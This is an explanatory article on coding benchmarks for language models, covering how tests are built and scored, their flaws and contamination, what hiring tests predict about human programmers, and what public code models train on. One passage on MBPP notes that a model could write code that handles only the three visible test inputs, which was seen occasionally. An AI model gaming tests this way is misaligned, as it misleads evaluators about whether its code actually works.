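# Coding interview problems, programming contests and public code as tests of software-engineering ability in language models

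## What are these tests, and how is a model's code scored?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues. It learns this from a very large body of text and code, called its training corpus. If the text describes what some software should do, the model can continue it by writing the software. Researchers measure how well models do this using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, designed to compare models.

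Coding benchmarks are used to judge software-engineering ability, but none covers all of an engineer's work. Besides writing code, engineers find out what customers need, design systems, look for faults in other people's programs and review each other's changes. Researchers have mostly built benchmarks from four kinds of material: exercises like those in job interviews, problems from programming contests, questions from the help site Stack Overflow, and bug reports from public software projects. Nearly all of this material is on the open internet, where model developers also gather training data, and much of the argument about what the scores mean comes from that overlap.

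### Where the tasks come from

The best-known set of interview-style exercises is HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code. HumanEval has 164 small problems, some of them comparable to simple interview questions. The prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, usually with an example or two, and the model has to write the rest. One problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. This takes one line of code, and Codex got it right on about nine attempts in ten. In another problem, the prompt contains a function that scrambles a text by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the model has to write the function that unscrambles it. Codex got that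 right about once in 200 attempts.

Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had learned from 54 million repositories on GitHub, the largest site for publishing code. (A repository is the stored files and change history of a software project.) They pointed out that more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a popular contest website. A model might pass a test made of such problems by reproducing an answer it had seen. The presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. Writing new problems avoided it only for a while, because Chen and colleagues published HumanEval on GitHub with its reference solutions, and anyone who collected GitHub code afterwards could collect the answers too.

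A Google team built a similar set in the same year. For MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write a short problem, a solution and three tests. They ended up with 974 problems, typically one sentence long with a five-line solution. One asks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. (73 is: its reverse is 37, and twice 37 is 74.)

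Contest problems are longer and harder. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduces APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites where programmers share problems. APPS is modelled on how companies assess job candidates. It has 3,639 introductory problems, 5,000 at the level of a technical interview and 1,361 at the level of student competitions. The problems average 293 words. An introductory task may be to count the vowels in a string.

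CodeContests came a year later, from the team behind AlphaCode, a system for competing in such contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) gives a problem called "Backspace" as an example of medium difficulty. You type out one string letter by letter, but at any point you may press backspace instead of the next letter. The program must decide whether you can end up with a second given string. For example, you can turn "ababa" into "ba" but not into "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so trying every combination of key presses would take far too long. A solver has to notice that working backwards from the end makes the problem easy. Finding an idea like this is most of the work in contest programming, and HumanEval requires little of it.

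Li and colleagues also dealt with contamination differently, by splitting their data by date. Everything the model learned from was public by 14 July 2021, and the 165 test problems appeared after 21 September of that year. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training corpus. A problem newer than the cutoff cannot have been in the corpus, though a very similar older problem may have been. LiveCodeBench, a later benchmark, applies the same idea by adding new contest problems as they appear.

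Some tests take more practical tasks from Stack Overflow. In a typical question there, someone asks which library function will turn the values of one column in a table into separate columns. The main example of such a test is DS-1000, a 2022 benchmark of data-science problems.

The fourth source is the daily work of public software projects. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. In these projects, a user who finds a bug or wants a feature writes an issue, and someone who has a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded most of the 11,407, either because the code would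 not install or because no test went from failing to passing.

Each task gives the model the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the human change that originally resolved the issue. On average, it touches 33 lines in fewer than two files. In one task, the documentation generator Sphinx formats a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The fix is short, but the solver has to find the right function and then see how a neighbouring function handles the same setting.

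Claude 2, the best of the first models, resolved only 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked some files, and the model had to write its change in one go from those, with no way to look at others. Given exactly the files that the gold patch had edited, it resolved 4.8%. Current systems work as agents, which are models that work in steps with tools. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent reads the repository, changes files, runs tests and repeats until the task is complete or it needs a human. The software that gives the model tools and instructions, and so turns it into an agent, is called the scaffold. A score on SWE-bench is therefore always a score for a model and a scaffold together, and two published results for the same model can differ because they used different scaffolds.

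### How the scoring works

All these benchmarks score a model's code by running it. A unit test feeds the program some input and checks the output. A solution counts as correct if it passes every test for its task, and the usual scores give no partial credit. Comparing the code letter by letter with a reference solution would be useless, because there are endless ways to write a correct program. Looser measures of similarity are not much better. Chen and colleagues tried a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping fragments of text, and found that wrong programs often scored higher on it than right ones.

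The tests are normally hidden from the model. Contest problems include one or two examples, and the rest are withheld, as they are from human contestants. MBPP is an exception, because its task descriptions include the same three tests used for scoring. A model could in principle write code that handles only those three inputs. Austin and colleagues checked for this with extra tests and found that it happened only occasionally.

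SWE-bench uses two kinds of test because a change to a large program can fix one thing and break another. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the change resolved the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the change. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. In the Sphinx task, a model edited the correct function but wrote it as though the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the attempt scored zero.

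A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers often sample several. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Earlier researchers had drawn k attempts per task and counted the tasks with at least one success, but that figure jumps around from run to run. Chen and colleagues steadied it by drawing a larger batch. Let the model write n programs for a task (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

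pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every pick of k programs from the n, and the top counts the picks that contain only failures. So the fraction is the chance of drawing k failures. One minus the fraction is the chance of drawing at least one success, and the benchmark score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

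Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the same as the success rate. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs from the ten, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ from the success rate of 0.3 gives a lower figure, 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. It treats a rate measured on ten programs as the model's true rate, which makes the result too low on average.

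The meaning of a score depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure shows that at least one of the hundred programs was usually correct, which is of limited help to a person who has no tests with which to find it. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program in a hundred for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. "Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" used a compromise for contests, where wrong submissions are penalized. AlphaCode could write as many programs as it liked but submit only ten, and it had to choose them without the hidden tests.

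### When the tests get it wrong

A test suite can accept an incorrect program because none of its inputs triggers the fault, or reject a correct one because it checks for something that isn't in the task description.

HumanEval's 58th problem shows how easily the first error happens. The function should return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements but then converted them into a data type that does not keep order. The order still came out right on the short lists in HumanEval's tests, so the program passed.

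Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this example to introduce EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution for each problem and had it suggest about 30 awkward inputs. A second program then generated up to a thousand more by making small random changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. They ran the reference solution on each input to get the expected output. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and almost every model's score fell. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

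| Model | Original HumanEval | With the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

For GPT-4, 20 of the 145 programs that had passed, about one in seven, were wrong. The order of the models also changed. Liu and colleagues emphasized this result, but it deserves some caution because Phind-CodeLlama went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead, out of 164, and gaps of that size are too small to rank models by under either set of tests. A selection of about 16 tests per problem lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0, nearly as far as the full set did, so the number of tests did not matter much.

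Wrong programs also passed the tests in contest benchmarks, and did so more often. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved from each of several benchmarks, and read one accepted program for each problem. The share of wrong programs was 30% on HumanEval, 60% on APPS, and 62% on the first version of CodeContests. One cause was that Codeforces does not show the full text of test inputs longer than about 400 characters, so tests copied from the site leave out the long ones. After the team generated more tests and dropped the problems that still had too few, the figure for CodeContests fell to 4%, though many accepted programs were still too slow to count in a real contest. These percentages are somewhat high for ordinary use, because the model had between 200 and a million tries at each problem, which made it likely that some wrong program would pass.

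Hendrycks and colleagues had put the rate of such errors in APPS at under 1%, but they used a different denominator. Their model passed 12 of the problems with only two tests, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. They divided the 8 by all of the nearly 900 problems of that type, most of which the model had failed. The rate among passes, 8 out of 12, is the better guide to whether a pass can be believed.

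The opposite error, rejecting correct code, gets less attention because people see it only if they read the failures. Austin and colleagues found it when they reviewed MBPP. One problem asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without making clear which squares to count. Others had tests that required a rounded answer, though the description didn't mention rounding. The researchers rewrote or removed such problems, leaving 426 that they had verified by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions of MBPP, the same model scored 63% on the original and 79% on the edited one.

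Reference solutions can be faulty too. Liu and colleagues found 18 faulty ones in HumanEval, or 11%. One, a date-checking function, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. HumanEval's own tests didn't include that date, but EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solution, so it would have marked correct programs as wrong. The team therefore rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

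The danger is greater in SWE-bench, because the project's developers wrote the tests for one particular fix. Jimenez and colleagues excluded tasks whose tests call a function that the gold patch introduced, since no solver could guess its name. Other over-specific tests and some vaguely written issues stayed in. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), these were among the reasons OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified.

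The short exercises no longer separate the best models. Michels and colleagues call the early benchmarks saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to rise much further. The remaining failures may then reflect the tests as much as the models. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the reports for three frontier models in October 2026 and found nine coding benchmarks, none of which was HumanEval, MBPP, APPS or CodeContests. Researchers still use the old sets to study smaller models and training methods. For example, *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train models from scratch, includes HumanEval and MBPP among its tests.

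### What a score is supposed to measure

Even if the tests were perfect and no model had seen the answers, a high score might show only skill at the benchmark, not skill at software engineering. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, since neither trait can be observed directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Of the eight coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues could analyse, only two had an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure.

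Construct validity has several parts, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another. One part is content validity, which is how fully the tasks cover the important parts of an ability. HumanEval and MBPP fall short on this as tests of software engineering. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) lists multi-module programs, specialised libraries and old systems among the things they leave out. SWE-bench does better, but all of its tasks are in Python and 850 of the 2,294 come from one project, the web framework Django. Berndt and colleagues argue that passing the tests in current benchmarks shows that an agent can implement a change, but does not establish that it can work out requirements, review code, or design and maintain a system.

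Convergent validity means that models that rank high on one test of an ability also rank high on other tests of it. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of different abilities. People often cite convergent validity without checking discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings on two capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as rankings on two with the same label. The benchmarks were all single-exchange tasks, so the result may not carry over to agents working in a repository. But it does mean that agreement between two coding benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures coding in particular. Both could reflect the models' general capability, or how much their developers spent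 on training.

Predictive validity matters most to anyone choosing a model for work. A score has it if it forecasts something outside the test, such as whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, will accept the model's code. Tasks that resemble the job are neither necessary nor sufficient for predictive validity, so only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether a benchmark has it. Employers were the first to have such outcomes for interview exercises and contests, which they had been using on human programmers for years.

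## What do coding interviews and programming contests show about human programmers?

In a typical coding interview, a candidate has 45 minutes to an hour to solve a small programming problem on a whiteboard or in a plain text editor while an engineer from the company watches. Large technology firms may hold several in a day. According to *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing programming contests, firms also recruit contest medallists and have run their own contests, such as Google Code Jam. Candidates often complain that the problems have little to do with the work, but employers use them because they expect people who do well at them to do well at the job.

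### How well hiring tests predict job performance

Psychologists who study hiring express predictive validity as the correlation between people's scores on a selection test and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, so scores with a validity of 0.4 account for 16% of it.

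The standard estimates date from 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that most were too high. The table gives the 1998 estimates alongside the newer ones, which Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restated in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

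| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (a piece of the job itself) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a later analysis, the validity of cognitive tests was lower still, at 0.23. These figures are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, it is below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

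These figures cover all kinds of jobs, and a coding interview doesn't exactly match any one row. It is a work sample if the task resembles the job, and closer to a cognitive test if the task is a puzzle. A reasonable guess is that its correlation with job performance is between 0.2 and 0.4. That is useful to a company choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it leaves most of the differences in performance between engineers unexplained.

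The methods at the top of the table are mostly specific to a job. Sackett and colleagues relate this to an old distinction between samples and signs. A sample is a piece of the behaviour the employer wants, such as fixing a bug in a real program. A sign is evidence of an underlying trait, such as intelligence, that the employer expects to matter. Samples predict job performance better on average, and interview puzzles and contest problems are mostly signs.

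### Solving a problem while someone watches

An interview score also depends on things unrelated to programming. Behroozi and colleagues (2020), in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, gave 48 computer science students a problem that candidates had reported from interviews at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The task was to find the longest stretch of a text in which no letter repeats, such as "abc" in "abcabcbb". Everyone had a whiteboard and 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 26 students to solve it while thinking aloud in front of an experimenter, and 22 to solve it alone in a closed room.

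Fourteen of the 22 students who worked alone solved the problem (64%), against 10 of the 26 who had an observer (38%). The team also ran each program on three test cases. The median score was 3 for students who worked alone and 1 for those who were observed, and the paper bases its statement that being watched cuts performance by more than half on these medians. The mean fell less, from 2.29 to 1.58, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). All four women who worked alone solved the problem, while none of the observed women did, but this result rests on very few people and the team looked for it only afterwards.

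The watched students also had to talk as they worked, so the two groups differed in two ways. Several of these students said that talking while thinking was difficult in itself, so the observer may not have been the only cause of their worse performance. In a follow-up, Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) had candidates record their screens while thinking aloud alone, which lets the employer hear an explanation without anyone else in the room.

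Personality seems to matter as well. *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers* reports that better solvers had higher exam grades and more programming experience, but that conscientious engineers did worse. Sackett and colleagues estimate that conscientiousness correlates with slightly better job performance (0.21). If both findings hold for programmers, coding challenges penalize a trait that employers want.

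### Contest winners at Google

The best-known claim about contests and job performance came from Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, who said in a talk that having won a contest was a negative factor for job performance there. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) reports that Norvig suggested winners were used to hacking a solution together fast and moving on. People still repeat the remark, but Norvig later withdrew it because the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data.

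The original analysis had other problems. Bartholomew Furrow, in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), explains that a Google team built a statistical model to predict employees' performance from many features at once, and that the feature for taking part in contests got a negative weight. The feature did not distinguish the winner of a major tournament from someone who had lost a regional round. When features overlap, the weight on one of them also means little by itself. Furrow used to lead the engineering of Google Code Jam and is hardly neutral, but these criticisms don't depend on his neutrality.

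Even a solid negative correlation among Google's employees would not have shown that contest winners make worse engineers, because Google had already selected those employees. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. If it hired them for high scores, their scores are all fairly similar, and the correlation shrinks. Psychologists call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those hired, divided by the spread among all applicants. If the company hires on the test alone, the correlation among those hired is

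r(hired) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If an employer hires the half of applicants who score highest on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is about 0.60 times that among all applicants (this ratio is called u). A test with a validity of 0.42 among applicants would then show a correlation with job performance of only about 0.27 among employees.

Under this formula, a correlation can shrink close to zero but can't become negative. It can become negative only if the company selects on the test together with something else. *Berkson's paradox* gives a toy example. Suppose contest skill and job skill each run from 0 to 100 and are unrelated, and a university admits anyone whose two scores add up to at least 150. A student with 100 for contests needs only 50 for job skill, while a student with 60 needs at least 90. Among those admitted, the better contestants are therefore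 worse at the job on average. If the scores are evenly spread in the whole population, the correlation among admitted students is −0.5.

Contest skill can correlate negatively with job performance among a company's employees even when it helps on the job. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulated a company hiring from a population in which the two were positively related. With ideal hiring, the correlation among employees stayed positive, at almost 0.2, but it turned negative when the company gave contests too much weight. The remedy in that case is to give contests less weight, not to avoid winners, because that would discard useful information. Furrow thinks Google did overweight contests in the early 2000s. In Furrow's own case, a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam were enough for an internship after one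 phone interview.

Norvig reported another odd pattern in *Coders at Work*, a 2009 book of interviews that *Interviewing* (2010) quotes. Among people Google had hired, getting the worst possible score from one interviewer was one of the best indicators of later success. Selection can explain this too, since a candidate hired despite such a score must have strongly impressed someone else.

Range restriction is also why the estimates in the table fell. Earlier researchers had corrected for it by raising the observed correlations, often by a lot. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, who had been hired by other means, and Sackett and colleagues found that the proper correction for such groups is usually under 10%. Critics argue that leaving the correction out makes the new figures too low. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett's team replied that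 the resulting error is modest.

Some weak evidence supports contests as a test of engineering ability. *From Code to Career* (Akib, Muhammed and colleagues, 2025) linked the records of 625 Codeforces users to their job status and found that people with higher ratings tended to have better jobs. The study measured who gets hired and did not measure how well they then work. Since firms recruit from contests, ratings would be linked to jobs to some extent even if contest skill were useless at work.

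### From the puzzle to the programmer

When a candidate solves an unfamiliar puzzle in 45 minutes, the interviewer infers that the candidate can probably also learn a new library, follow a colleague's code and notice when a requirement makes no sense. The interview doesn't test these other skills, so the interviewer relies on their tendency to go together with puzzle-solving in people.

Researchers established that fact by studying people, and it may not hold for anything else. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of Raven's matrices, a common part of IQ tests in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. In humans, high scores go with a general ability to reason about new problems. But AI systems have been able to score well on IQ tests for decades, including some that could do little else.

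The interviewer's conclusion rests on at least three assumptions that are doubtful for a language model, one of which is that practice is limited. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that models have had access to far more practice material and old tests than a person could memorise in a 20-hour preparation course. The assumption is also doubtful for people. *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (2025) describes "LeetCoders", named after a popular practice site, who memorise solutions without necessarily understanding them. But a person has time for only a limited number of problems before an interview, while a model may have trained on most of the published ones.

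The second difficulty is memory. A person who saw a similar problem two years ago has usually forgotten the details and must work out part of the solution again. Models don't store their training text perfectly either, but a model trained on hundreds of versions of the same idea can gain a lot from a partial memory of a solution.

The third assumption is that skills develop together. Anyone who has become good at contests has spent years running programs, reading error messages and finding their own mistakes, and could hold a conversation long before that. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) describes a system called ConceptNet that matched a four-year-old on a verbal IQ test. Newspapers reported that it was as clever as a young child, but it could not make up a story or follow directions. Current models can do both, but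 the same mistake is still easy to make, because a model can be far better than most engineers at one task and worse than a beginner at another that people find easier.

Other parts of the inference still hold for models. To the extent that a test is a sample of the work, a pass is direct evidence that a model can do that work, such as writing sorting functions, however it learned to. A correct answer to a truly new problem also shows that the model did more than repeat a stored solution. Models also don't have to work in front of an observer, which greatly lowered students' scores in Behroozi and colleagues' study, so in that respect models' scores are less distorted than human candidates' scores.

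*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that a human test score has no established meaning for a model until someone validates the test on models. This argument does not prove that coding tests are invalid for models.

### How employers changed their tests

Now that candidates can use models, a correct answer in a remote interview no longer shows who did the reasoning. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites a survey of 32 people involved in recruiting software engineers, most of whose organisations had not adjusted their methods in response. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), 58% of hiring professionals said they often or always asked candidates about their experience with AI tools, but only 27% were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill. Some employers ban the tools to see a candidate's unaided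 ability, while others allow them and look at how candidates check and explain the result.

Making the test harder works only for a while. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home exercise that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved more or less on the first attempt, soon after Elicit wrote it.

In January 2026, Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* described a take-home test that Anthropic had used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on AI chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. More than 1,000 people took the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume thinks the test predicted performance on the job. The top scorer in an early batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the best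 performers came straight from university with little else to recommend them. This is one manager's impression, and it is subject to range restriction because it covers only the people who were hired.

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume started a second version from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score on that version in under an hour, then stopped because, like most people, it wrongly concluded that the chip's memory speed allowed no further gains. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick, and after two hours it had matched the best human result.

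Yet Anthropic still needed performance engineers. Their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that those systems were correct and simplifying code that Claude had written. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. The test had apparently picked out good engineers among human candidates, whose high scores were a sign of these other skills. Opus 4.5's equally high score was not such a sign, so Anthropic could not use the test to judge whether a model could replace its engineers.

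For the next version Hume adapted a hard problem from real work, rearranging data on a chip without causing delays in its memory. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Hume later thought the problem was a poor choice, because engineers on many platforms had struggled with it and the model had plenty of training data to draw on. The version that Opus 4.5 could not solve consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, modelled on a series of video games. It resembles the job much less, but early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work. Hume did not know how long the test would last.

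## What code are models trained on, and how does it shape what they do well?

Anthropic's hiring test finally became too hard for Claude Opus 4.5 when its puzzles used a programming language that almost nobody writes. Models learn to program mainly from public code, which covers some languages, libraries (collections of ready-made functions) and kinds of task far more than others.

The leading laboratories do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot say exactly what is in them. The corpora published by open projects, which draw on the same public sites, are the best guide available, though the proportions in a closed corpus may be quite different.

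### The supply of public code

For Codex, Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of Python files in May 2020, removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, and trained on the remaining 159 GB.

Later corpora cover many languages. The best-known open one is The Stack, from BigCode, a collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Its first version had 6.4 terabytes of code, spread very unevenly across 384 languages. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a model that BigCode trained on a cleaned-up part of The Stack. Python and PHP each made up just under 8% of that part, Rust 1.2%, OCaml 0.13% and Racket 0.004%, or about 30 megabytes.

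Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built the second version of The Stack from the archive of the non-profit Software Heritage, and describe it in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. The table shows the training data for the largest model they trained on it. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one.

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code from repositories, 619 languages | 775.5 | 84.9% |
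| Notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results) | 32.7 | 3.6% |
| Scientific papers | 30.3 | 3.3% |
| Mathematical web pages and Wikipedia | 20.5 | 2.2% |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Issues | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | 1.1% |
| Code paired with its compiler's internal version | 6.0 | 0.7% |
| Small sets of mathematics and coding problems | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| Documentation | 1.6 | 0.2% |

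Most of this is finished code, with no record of how its writers arrived at it. Pull requests and issues record more of that process, but they make up just over 3% of the total. The team started with about 300 million pull requests, dropped those that nobody had approved or merged, and thinned out the rest to 3.3 million. The training data therefore contains many changes that maintainers accepted and very few that they refused.

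Contest material is a small part of the corpus, but it closely resembles the benchmarks. The small problem sets include the 5,000 training problems of APPS and more than 13,000 solutions from CodeContests. To make the compiler pairs, the team also used about four million accepted solutions to programming problems.

Some newer corpora include each project's history, so models can learn how code changes as well as how it looks when finished. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) lists several, including one that stores a file's contents before and after each of 57.7 million changes.

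### Filtering, duplicates and rewriting

Much of what people upload to GitHub is of little use for learning to program. Lozhkov and colleagues removed enormous files, machine-generated files and files that were mostly data. They also left out code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who passes on a modified version to do so on the same terms. Most of the Linux kernel has such a licence. Finally, they cut their Java code from 480 GB to 200 GB and their JavaScript from 277 GB to 200 GB, which brought both close to the 191 GB of Python.

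Removing duplicates matters because programmers often copy files, and repetition wastes computing power and encourages a model to memorise. Chopra cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of a corpus 100 times made a model perform like one half its size. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, BigCode's program breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens, then estimates what fraction of all the different runs in two files appear in both. If the fraction is 0.7 or more, the program treats the files as duplicates and keeps only one. For example, if two files have 100 different runs each and share 83, the fraction is 83/117, or 0.71, so the program removes one of them. This step removed 78% of the notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle.

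Project histories are harder to clean. Chopra measured 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that a typical history contains the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code, and 89 in a group of 25 large, long-running projects. Removing exact copies eliminates almost nothing, because each version of a file differs slightly from the last. BigCode's near-duplicate program reduces the 19 copies to about two, but it keeps whichever version it processes first, so it kept the current version of only 52% of files. Sorting the versions newest first raised this to 94%. This ordering can also leave the bug fixes that models must write in SWE-bench in the training data, since a fix usually stays in later versions of the file.

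Developers also use programs and models to make new training code from existing code. One set in the StarCoder2 corpus contains more than 200,000 examples in Lua, Racket and OCaml, which its makers produced by automatically translating Python functions and checking the translations with unit tests. This gives a model practice in languages with little published code. Rewriting Python code as other Python code may add less that is new. Olmo 3, an open model, trained at a late stage on CraneCode, a heavily filtered and rewritten collection of Python code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave the model the beginnings of functions from CraneCode. It completed 1.2% of them almost word for word before training on the collection and 1.6% afterwards. Before that training, it had either seen very similar code or could guess the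 code from the context.

### How frequency becomes ability

A model learns by predicting its training data, so it gets the most practice on whatever appears there most often. Code that opens a file and loops over its lines, for example, appears in many repositories with small variations, which gives a model repeated chances to learn what the versions have in common.

Meeus and colleagues looked for this effect in functions with logic that a model would be unlikely to invent, such as hard-coded business rules. They gave four open models the start of functions from their training data and asked for the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs each. The team counted a function as memorised if the two versions behaved alike but looked different, and a similar model that had not trained on that data failed to reproduce the behaviour. Between 0.3% and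 3.4% of functions met this test, depending on the model and data. The corpus tended to contain many variants of these functions that did the same thing in different code. A model can therefore still learn a piece of logic from differently written versions after a duplicate filter has removed copies that look alike.

Old code is another source of error. When a library renames a function, code that uses the old name stays on GitHub and is often more common than code that uses the new one. A model trained on both may write the old name. Chopra cites a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 had a newer version in their own repository, and that about one in six of those newer versions was a bug fix. That work didn't include training models to measure the harm. An agent can avoid some of these errors by running its code and reading the error messages, but a model that answers in one go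 can't.

Companies keep most of their software private, including old systems that still run their business, and some have their own programming languages. Models aren't trained on this code unless their developers obtain it from somewhere other than public sites. Meeus and colleagues note that training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions, so newer models may be trained on more private code.

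### Python and popular libraries by default

The code most common in a model's training data also affects which tools the model chooses. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but at least one model answer used it in 192 of those tasks. No answer used Polars, a newer competitor of the table-handling library pandas.

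The team then asked for the initial code for five projects for which Python is a questionable choice because it runs slowly, such as a trading platform that must react fast. Each of the eight models answered 100 times per project, and Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a fast language that suits several of these projects. Yet when the researchers asked each model which language would be best, its top recommendation differed from the language it used most in 33 of the 40 cases, so the models could often name a more suitable language but usually didn't write in it.

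These were fairly old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer systems also favor Python. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents, including Claude Code, carry out research projects. They wrote nearly everything in Python and the rest as shell scripts, even for work on operating systems, where C would be normal. The choice of language matters less in an existing repository, because the project already has one.

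Python's share of public code is too small to explain such a strong preference. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they build corpora or in later training. Open models fit this explanation. BigCode, for instance, gave its first StarCoder model extra training on Python alone. Benchmarks also give developers a reason to favour Python. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of open agents' source code, found that most were aimed at Python repositories, mainly because SWE-bench consists of them.

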